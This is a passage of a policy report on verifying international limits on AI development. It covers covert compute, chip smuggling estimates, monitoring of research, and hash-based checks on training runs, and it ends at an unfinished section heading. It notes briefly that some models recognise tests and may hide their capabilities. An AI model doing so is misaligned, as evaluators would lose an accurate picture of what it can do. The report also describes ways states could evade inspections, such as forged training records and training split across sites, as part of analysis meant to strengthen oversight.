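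Monitors need the utility's cooperation to get electricity records, and access to the airspace to fly drones over a site. A state hiding a site could refuse both, and it might avoid the public grid altogether. In one scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China builds a covert AI programme under a hydroelectric dam. Satellites matter so much in this case because monitors can use them without anyone's permission.

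The number of H100-equivalents that fit in a small site is also rising. Nvidia's B200, a later chip, performs about 2.5 times as many operations as an H100 for roughly 1.4 times the power. A 10 MW site full of B200s would therefore match well over 17,000 H100s, but from outside it would look much the same as a 10 MW site full of H100s.

### What a hidden site could train

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the earlier examples assume that a training run uses 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The table shows this figure multiplied by the number of chips at each site, and how long each site would take to reach three totals.

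| H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 289 days | 8 years | About 800 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 500,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 | Under 2 hours | 14 hours | 58 days |

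Those three totals are the limits in four proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. One would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, another those above 10^25, and two those above 10^27. In a month, a state could break the strictest limit with 1,000 chips, in a building with the same chillers as a hospital, or the 10^25 limit with 10,000 chips. To break the 10^27 limit within a year, it would need about 80,000 chips, and a site that big would be difficult to hide.

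Satellites could therefore greatly help enforce a limit of 10^27, but that limit would allow some very capable models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that. A limit of 10^24 would be low enough to stop those models, but satellites would do little to help enforce it. The compute needed for a given capability also falls every year, so to keep controlling the same capability, negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, eventually to a level that satellites could not help enforce.

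DeepSeek needed only a small site to train V3. The 2,048 chips it used would need about 2 MW by the rule of thumb above. That makes the cluster smaller than the largest site that Clymer's program missed, so satellite analysts could easily have overlooked it.

Some proposals also limit how fast a group of connected chips can work, so that nobody can get round a limit on total computation by training for longer. One would ban clusters above 10^19 operations a second and another would ban those above 10^20, equivalent to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed. Both would require licences for clusters a hundredth of the size they ban. The strictest proposal would require owners to accept monitoring from 16 H100s upwards. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, so inspectors could enforce that rule only if they knew who had bought the chips.

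A state could also split a training run between several buildings. Developers put chips close together partly because the chips have to exchange results during training, but newer methods need much less communication between sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these methods to make thresholds harder to enforce. With these methods, ten sites with 1,000 chips each could do much of the computation of one site with 10,000, without the cooling towers that might expose the larger site.

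### Counting chips instead of buildings

Monitors can also start from the factories and work out where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, which put production so far at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and nearly 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

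They treat this million H100s as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place would need about a gigawatt, so a state would have to divide them between many sites to hide them. If the chips could work together, they could perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than any of the four agreements would allow. The count of traced chips is also more reassuring than it should be, because analysts may know which company bought a chip but not which building it is in.

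Future chips are easier to control than existing ones because their supply depends on TSMC, three makers of fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory to an inspected data centre, monitors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking would still work if the limit were low, because inspectors would follow each chip individually. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first.

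### How many chips smugglers have moved

Chip smuggling into China is a real test of chip tracking. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and American officials and journalists have a strong interest in finding violations. They still don't know how many chips have got through, even to within a factor of five.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) collected evidence of chip smuggling from press investigations. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Sellers used foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 20,000 to 800,000.

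Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total AI compute. The estimate combines the results of two methods.

Epoch AI first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legitimate channels, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. The estimate depends heavily on the second adjustment. Assuming 150,000 of these H100-equivalents did reach China, the true total would be 1.5 million if investigators catch 10 per cent of all smuggling, 600,000 if they catch a quarter, and just under 190,000 if they catch 80 per cent. Epoch AI considered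 that whole range of detection rates plausible.

Second, the researchers looked at the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. They multiplied the probable number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a central estimate of about 700,000, compared with about 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates aren't fully independent because both rely on some of the same press reports.

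Two alleged cases account for most of the chips in the first count. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that sent servers on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown where the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

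Investigators still hadn't settled who owned Megaspeed by late 2026. In September, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported that the company had a complicated set of ultimate owners who might have ties to China. C4ADS also used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 each, that is fewer than 500 chips, so the search found only a tiny part of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved.

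Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from intelligence agencies. Many probably run in ordinary commercial data centres, because their buyers wanted to get round an export ban and had no reason to hide the building. Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet, which American rules generally allow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States should make cloud companies identify their customers because the uncertainty is so wide. That would help with rented chips, but not with finding chips that a state had bought for its own site.

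### Plan A's estimate of a covert project

The most detailed public estimate of what a state could hide comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit.

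The plan's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently. Under these conditions, it estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The range is an 80 per cent interval, meaning a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

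The estimate treats a project as hidden until the evidence for it is unambiguous, so it covers projects that the United States suspects as well as those it knows nothing about. American analysts might know about missing shipments and odd construction projects, and have a worried informant, without being able to prove anything.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and that investigators could trace most of the rest through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In total, he writes, they would find about 98.5 per cent of chips. He takes the remaining 1.5 per cent as the worst case, and reports the team's calculation that China would need more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage.

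Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents in smuggled chips was about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice the top of Plan A's range. But Plan A assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and the same chips would be only 0.3 per cent of that. The range is therefore plausible if the stock grows as quickly as Plan A assumes and China has only a year to prepare. A state that began three or four years early could probably hide more, and so could one whose rival kept poor records.

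### Would anyone find it later?

The estimate applies to the day the deal begins, and its authors think a covert project would have trouble staying hidden after that. One of them gave the team's figures in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz. The team sees about a 10 per cent chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts before 2040 without being found. Such a project would have roughly a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal models for its research, because monitors would be watching their use. The team is more worried about the deal itself, which it thinks has about a 50 per cent chance of having collapsed or badly weakened by that point.

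The 10 per cent comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, and its authors say members of their team had different intuitions about it. Some of their confidence about later years depends on technology that doesn't exist in a reliable form, such as lie detectors accurate enough to use when questioning officials and scientists.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes that the deal would work without trust, because each country would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. The plan needs declarations that cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, and much of the technology for checking them isn't ready. This is a strong objection to the 98.5 per cent figure, because inspectors can count the chips at a declared site very accurately but won't know how many are missing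 if the original sales records are wrong.

Other critics think the worry about covert projects is overstated. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that two governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would also be too frightened to cheat. The same reader put the chance that spies would expose a covert project at more than 70 per cent, and thought most of its chips would fail after about five years, with no legal way to replace them. Another reader replied that each government would still gain from having slightly better AI than its rival, so if both believed AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and then be tempted to exceed it. The point about worn-out chips is harder to answer, because a project that had to last until 2040 would need new chips from factories that inspectors were watching.

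A third group thinks that counting chips misses the main danger. A reader suggested that researchers might discover a method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superhuman AI. The American and Chinese governments could then both run such systems in secret, and no plausible search would find them. A member of the Plan A team replied that sudden leaps using far less compute than usual have been rare. Evidence on scale from Gundlach and colleagues supports that reply, though a new approach might not follow the pattern of past methods.

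### Why a small share can still be a lot of compute

A share of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent is still a large number of chips. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, it comes to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The supplement's central estimate was about 1.5 million when the plan came out, before allowing for the chance that somebody would find the project. In the part of the scenario where China cheats, the secret project has about 500,000. For comparison, xAI, one of the leading American developers, had roughly 660,000 at the end of 2025.

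The low end of the range would allow 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is 700 times the strictest proposed limit and 70 times the next strictest. The central estimate would allow about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time, well above all the proposed limits. A hidden project of that size could train models more powerful than most of those on sale in 2026, even with less than 1 per cent of the world's compute.

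How much this matters depends on the danger. If a state wants a decisive military advantage, its share of the world's compute is important, because rivals with much more can stay ahead and build defences. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of the plan, say that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with legal projects. If the danger is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the absolute amount of compute matters more, because such a model would be just as harmful even if ten others were better.

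Better algorithms may eventually make up for even a large shortage of compute. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a project with 30 times less compute than the leaders would need about three years to match what the leaders can do today, as long as it could use all the new methods. Plan A tries to prevent this by slowing down algorithmic research while the number of chips in legal data centres keeps growing, because a secret project can copy published methods but would still have to obtain its own chips. Critics ask what would stop the project's own scientists from rediscovering the forbidden methods. Plan A answers that they would make slow progress with so little compute.

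A complete halt to AI development would make hidden chips more valuable. Under Plan A, a project with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little, because the legal projects would be far ahead of it. One of the plan's authors, replying to readers, considered a world where everybody else had stopped and the advanced chip factories had been destroyed. In that world, the same project might by 2040 be only a few years from automating AI research. A stricter treaty therefore needs better detection, because a cheat would have fewer competitors.

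The state would also have to house the chips. At a kilowatt each, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 500 MW, far too much for one inconspicuous building. Dividing them between 50 sites of 10,000, or 500 sites of 1,000, would make them much harder to see from space. But every site needs builders, technicians and delivery drivers, any of whom might talk. If each of 50 sites had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure in a year, the chance that all of them would stay secret would be 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent.

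## Can dangerous AI research be noticed before it becomes a product?

A few researchers with a single server can often develop a new AI method, and nobody outside the team is likely to notice. Monitors have a better chance of noticing later, when the team tries the method on a large model. Monitors can also watch research inside companies that give them access, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

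Algorithms are harder to monitor than any other input to AI. Chips pass through factories, customs posts and data centres, while a researcher can explain a new training method in a few pages or carry it abroad in their head. The owner still has the method after somebody copies it, so checking for missing items won't reveal a leak.

### How many chips does a new method need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. He chose innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and in Meta's Llama 3 because both companies had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP of all the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

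For the transformer, he added up the training compute for every model in the original 2017 paper, including versions built only to test the effect of removing a part, and got 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The researchers used one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as an H100. At the rate used earlier, a single H100 could repeat all their experiments in about 28 hours.

Half of the 36 innovations took no more than about 10^21 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half needed no more than eight H100s, which fit into one server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Nine needed almost no computation because they speed up a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of those nine still needed many chips at once. For example, a 2021 method for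 dividing training between chips was tested on the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

The hardware result is weaker than it sounds. Barnett's table omits the hardware's speed for 13 of the 36 innovations, including six of the seven that took more than 10^23 FLOP. Research also now needs more compute. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10^21 FLOP, and seven of them took between 6.6 × 10^22 and 3.9 × 10^23, which would take eight H100s between eight months and nearly four years.

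Barnett found that the compute behind a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That would give monitors only limited help, because a site with 1,000 H100s could finish even the largest 2024 project in 11 days and needs only the kind of chillers found on a hospital.

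Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. They leave out failed experiments and later tests on bigger models, so the research used more compute than they show. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, so a team with fewer chips might have managed with less. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and anything that companies kept secret. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to restrict AI research as well as chips, but his full table is public, so others can check his result.

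The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much a small group can do on one server. Its volunteers use eight H100s, according to a summary of METR's analysis on the website 4o4-ai. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that their 33-fold speedup took 82 steps, and that two of the most active contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A secret team could work through failed ideas in the same way without outsiders seeing them. The contest can't show how many of the successful ideas would help a frontier model.

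### Why researchers eventually need bigger experiments

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher cites two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who have described this problem. Gundlach and colleagues also found innovations whose benefits depend on scale. A secret team could screen ideas on a few chips, but it would need many more chips to learn which ideas would improve a frontier model.

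Scher proposes a check on large training runs. Under an international agreement, inspectors would already be monitoring most large clusters, so a team with a small secret site might try to use one for its big training run. Before any such run, the owner would submit the training code, and an automated reviewer would check it for new methods relevant to frontier AI. This would make it harder for a secret team to benefit from its discoveries, but it would not stop a state that had hidden enough chips to do the large run itself.

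### How many people would monitors have to watch?

Few people can advance the frontier, so monitors could in principle watch the researchers instead of the research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, collected these rough estimates:

| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
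| Those critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | About a million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 starts from the contributor lists that six developers published with their models, which total 2,708 names. Scher and colleagues then allowed for companies that publish no such list, including Anthropic and xAI. Their figure for the smallest group is based partly on an interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to build a frontier model.

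In their 2026 paper, Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of people to monitor ranges from thousands to tens of millions, and regard tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. The right number depends on what monitors fear. If only an experienced team could make a dangerous advance, a government might track the few thousand people who could join one. But Scher and colleagues concede that an entirely new approach to AI might take only a few researchers with ordinary hardware, who might not be on anyone's list. The lists also date from a time when frontier research was legal and people put their names to it. A state planning a covert project could train people who had never published anything.

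Scher guesses that a ban would still cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because companies would lose their investors and researchers would risk prison. He calls the figure speculative. If it is right, people determined to hide their work would make up a much larger share of the researchers who remained.

### Scher's 28 ways to check a ban on research

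*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* assumes that governments have agreed to halt some AI research, and examines how they could check that everyone had stopped. Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state with a secret programme, good security and perhaps hidden data centres. The second is an established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is known to monitors and generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group with few resources, possibly acting from conviction.

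He sorts his 28 mechanisms by what they target:

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review by AI, resident auditors, advance review of research plans |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checks on training code, training data and what models are doing |
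| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing the theft of models that can do AI research, keeping algorithms secret |

The longest list is for declared organisations, which are the least likely to cheat on a large scale. For covert projects, Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best.

His first choice for declared organisations is code review by AI. Each organisation would give an automated reviewer all its code, experiment logs and research documents. The reviewer would look for signs of forbidden work, such as a new training algorithm, and give inspectors only information relevant to compliance. If it flagged something serious, a person would examine it more closely.

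Inspectors would have to check that the organisation had submitted all its code, including anything it ran elsewhere. They would also need an automated reviewer that could recognise a new method and that nobody could trick. Even a good reviewer would raise false alarms. If a company made 50,000 changes to its code in a week and the reviewer wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 50 harmless changes to examine. Each check could expose a trade secret to an inspector. The reviewer would have access to all the submitted code, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

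Resident auditors could notice things that never appear in code. The United States has kept full-time government inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at high-risk AI organisations. The auditors would watch daily operations and follow up anything odd. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would supply the auditors.

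Secrecy is a much bigger problem here than at a power plant. A Chinese auditor at an American AI company would need to understand its research well enough to recognise a forbidden method, and could then remember the method and take it home. Staff would also lose privacy, especially if governments added monitoring software to work computers, another measure Scher lists. He warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

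A less intrusive mechanism is to test models for unexplained gains. If an agreement has frozen both compute and research, models should stop improving. Evaluators would test each developer's models at the start and repeat the tests regularly. A clear rise in scores would suggest that somebody had used extra compute or found a better method. The developer would have to let evaluators access its models but could keep its code and research notes private.

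Scher ranks this mechanism near the bottom of its group. It can't detect a model that nobody has shown to the evaluators, and some models recognise tests and may hide what they can do. Nobody can yet accurately predict a model's capabilities from its inputs, so an unexpected score would only justify further investigation.

The recent sharp improvement in OpenAI's pretraining shows how little outsiders can learn from scores alone. Customers could test the new models throughout 2026, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from later training until OpenAI published the figures in November.

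### Where would the ban begin?

Monitors also need to know which research is forbidden, and Scher leaves that question open. The draft treaty would restrict work that greatly improves general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the compute it needs. It would allow research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

That line would be hard to apply in advance. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, a method from a 2015 paper on translating rare words. An inspector reading the project's plan would have seen translation research, which the treaty would presumably allow. The whole study took about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly six hours on one H100.

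Banning the exchange of ideas could also be unconstitutional in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. The Court might have ruled on the question after the government sued in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

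### When AI systems do the research

Monitoring researchers will become less useful as AI systems take over their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents' success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them. OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

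A secret project today needs both chips and experts, but Scher argues that it will no longer depend on experts once AI systems can do the research. A state would then have fewer specialists to recruit and fewer people who might talk. It would also need a capable model, but Scher doubts that a company's security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing one. The state could then run as many copies as its chips allowed, and a small model might run on consumer hardware.

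Governments can monitor AI systems in ways that few people would accept for human researchers. Reading all of a scientist's notes and messages would raise serious legal objections, while recording everything an AI agent does raises fewer. AI agents also write down much of their work as they go, including the code they run. However, monitors can record only the agents running on chips they can reach, and the logs may contain private material from the people who instructed the agents.

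METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of what AI agents could do with few chips in mid-2026. Six models each had up to $10,000 to beat a record that people had already optimised heavily. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR (2026) also reports that only 4 of 18 people in an Anthropic survey thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. Both results predate the much stronger models that came out that autumn.

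Progress in mathematics suggests how quickly AI research could speed up. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes how, after OpenAI upgraded one of its models, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saw answers to long-standing mathematics problems arrive one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of new pretraining methods could come as soon as 2027. Outsiders would see no new building or extra staff, and they might not learn of the discoveries until the company had trained a model with them.

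### Should all AI research be public?

Inspectors would have less to uncover if developers had to show their work to everyone. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, recommends both this and a slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that its first principle is buying time and its second is total research transparency.

Under Plan A, the public could see the code, experiments and training records of every frontier project almost immediately. Anyone could also buy computing time at the research data centres and run experiments on the latest models. The models' parameters would stay secret, even from the researchers, along with customers' data and some of the training data.

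Ajeya Cotra of METR argued for this proposal on Planned Obsolescence. Cotra repeats a friend's comparison of METR's current work to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, so that METR has to ask the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. If the research were public, outsiders could look for the unlocked doors themselves.

Cotra thinks openness would also make rules easier to write and enforce. Regulators wouldn't have to foresee every loophole, because experts could object when a company broke the spirit of a rule. Researchers at rival companies would be especially useful, since they have the right expertise and a strong motive to report a competitor. Full transparency would make it harder for a company to secretly train a model to serve the company's interests. Cotra doesn't expect governments to require full transparency and thinks outside auditors will probably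 have to monitor companies with more limited access.

The main objection is that a covert project could also read everything that is published. It would get the results of the world's best-funded research for free and could use its own chips to apply them. Small groups that nobody is watching could do the same, and no government can take back a method after publishing it.

The Plan A team accepts that methods would leak but doubts that secrecy would prevent it. It guesses, very roughly, that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would reach outsiders under full transparency. If researchers worked in secure sites and released only edited reports, the figure would still be 47 per cent, because people would remember what they learned. Keeping researchers and auditors inside, with almost no outside contact, would reduce it to 14 per cent.

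If legal projects made training ten times as efficient, and these percentages applied to the gain on a logarithmic scale, a covert project would become about 4.7 times as efficient under full transparency, 3 times with edited reports and 1.4 times with isolation. Full transparency would therefore give it about 1.6 times as much effective compute as edited reports would. This is a real drawback, but a modest one compared with the shortage of chips that Plan A expects a covert project to face. It would be much more serious if someone published a method that made a small number of chips dangerous.

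Plan A proposes slowing algorithmic research, which would also leave less to leak. It argues that companies would have less reason to look for new methods if they had to share them immediately. But a company could still profit from being the first to use a discovery, even if its rivals learned about it the same day.

Scher's paper recommends nearly the opposite, since one of its 28 mechanisms is to keep today's algorithms and data secret. The disagreement comes partly from different plans. If governments stop frontier research altogether, honest developers have little use for new methods, and publishing them mostly helps cheats. Under Plan A, research continues, and somebody has to judge whether each step is safe. Openness is more valuable then, because a small group of officials and company staff could easily miss something.

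Developers could also publish measurements of their progress without publishing their methods. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. Such reports could include measurements like OpenAI's loss figures, which showed a burst of progress but not how to reproduce it, though they also gave competitors a better idea of OpenAI's position. Companies would still be reporting on themselves, so an auditor would have to check the figures against their internal records.

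## Can inspectors tell what a known data centre is doing?

An inspector inside a data centre can count the chips and confirm that they are busy, but can't see what they are computing. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model and run research experiments in a single day, and the owner switches between these jobs by loading different software. Inspectors could find out what the chips are doing by reading the software and data, but few owners would let them. A data centre may hold a company's models and training methods, its customers' private messages and, if the company works for the armed forces, military secrets. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check what the chips did without showing anyone the software or data.

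### Snapshots of training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the basic scheme, in which each chip would pause at random moments and compute a hash of whatever part of the model was in its memory. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Anyone who has the data can recalculate the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the data, or find different data that give the same code. Inspectors would get the hash while the owner kept the data.

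Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce a training record that explained it, including the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and copies of the model saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would pick a few short stretches. For each stretch, they would start from one saved copy, repeat the training steps and check whether the result was close to the next copy. They would do this on an isolated group of chips that both sides trusted, and would learn only whether the record was genuine and whether the run broke a rule.

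Inspectors could catch a large run by examining surprisingly few chips. Suppose an owner with 100,000 H100s secretly uses some of them for a month on a run of 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, that takes about 3,800 chips. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, 95 per cent of them will have saved at least one by the end of the month. About 3.6 per cent of the owner's chips would then hold evidence, so inspectors who examined 63 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding some. Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could watch for runs of this size across 10 million chips worldwide, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Covering the 20 million or so frontier chips made by 2026 would take roughly twice as many inspectors. Small runs are much harder to catch. To find one the size of GPT-3 among the same 100,000 chips, inspectors would have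 to examine about 24,000 chips a year instead of 770.

The weak point is forgery, because an owner who has broken the rules knows the true record and may be willing to spend heavily on a false one that leads to the same hash. Researchers had already found ways to fool proof-of-learning, the earlier method Shavit built on, and Shavit left the problem open. It is still difficult, partly because training is hard to repeat exactly. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a newer way of checking training, explains that this happens when developers tune their systems for speed. Checkers therefore have to accept small differences, which a cheat can exploit. Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing something unrelated, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

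### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts Shavit's idea into a wider system for overseeing thousands of chips over several months. The system has six largely independent sources of evidence, called layers. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully.

| Layer | What it needs | Main weakness |
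|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | New chips wherever the existing ones are insecure | One side may not trust the other's chip suppliers |
| Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips | Hard to install and secure |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted clusters for re-running work | Unsolved technical problems |
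| Whistleblower programmes | No new technology | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | No new technology | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | No help from the target | Hard for third parties to check |

The last three layers could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

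Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their forecast allows for rapid algorithmic progress, training spread over many small sites, and secret military uses.

Under their scheme, equipment in the ordinary data centre produces hashes of the code, models and data in use. The owner later brings selected originals into a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there check the originals against the hashes and run the agreed tests, and only the results come out.

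The hashes could come from the confidential-computing features of some existing chips, or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months. If states wanted entirely new security features inside the chips, the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's compute.

Existing chip features may be enough for a regulator overseeing a domestic company. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could adapt them within two to three years to prove which model produced a given answer, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has documented offering such a service. Rival states have more reason to doubt these features, because a data centre's owner has unlimited physical access to its chips. Shavit notes that security experts generally accept that someone with such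 access can defeat a chip's protections.

### Limiting the network links

A simpler task is to check that a site only runs finished models and doesn't train new ones. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends, relies on this check for much of the world's compute. In 2026, a self-described non-expert assessed each of the plan's methods and tested some of them, and people who work on verification corrected parts of the assessment in the comments.

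The first method is to slow the connections between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. During training, racks constantly exchange model updates over a very fast internal network, but they need far less capacity to answer questions, because they mostly receive and send text. Plan A would remove the fast network. Inspectors would also have to cap the speed of the ordinary network, which is fast enough for training too.

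Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes a second for each rack, which might be enough for text, according to the assessment. Sending one full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes such limits as especially promising because they need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the owner's code.

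However, the low-communication methods that could help a state split a run between buildings would also help here. When the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B was trained, each group of chips worked alone for 30 steps before sharing a heavily compressed update. With the same compression, an update to a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send. If the 30 steps took five minutes, training would be roughly ten times slower than normal, far short of the thousandfold slowdown the assessment was aiming for. That target comes from Plan A's goal of keeping hidden chips to as little as a thousandth of the world's compute, since a cheat would gain little from monitored chips once they were slower than the hidden ones. Nobody knows whether Covenant's method would still work for a model that large, or with the thousands of groups in a frontier data centre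 instead of 20.

Reinforcement learning creates another gap, because much of it involves running a model on practice problems and scoring the answers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a developer could generate the answers on 95 per cent of its chips, at monitored sites, and calculate the changes to the model on the other 5 per cent, at a covert site. The developer would then have to load each new version of the model back into the monitored racks. One of the people behind Plan A's scheme made a similar point in the comments, adding that inspectors must therefore limit incoming data as well as outgoing. That would be a problem for models that process video or operate computers, which need to receive a lot of data.

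### Recording the traffic

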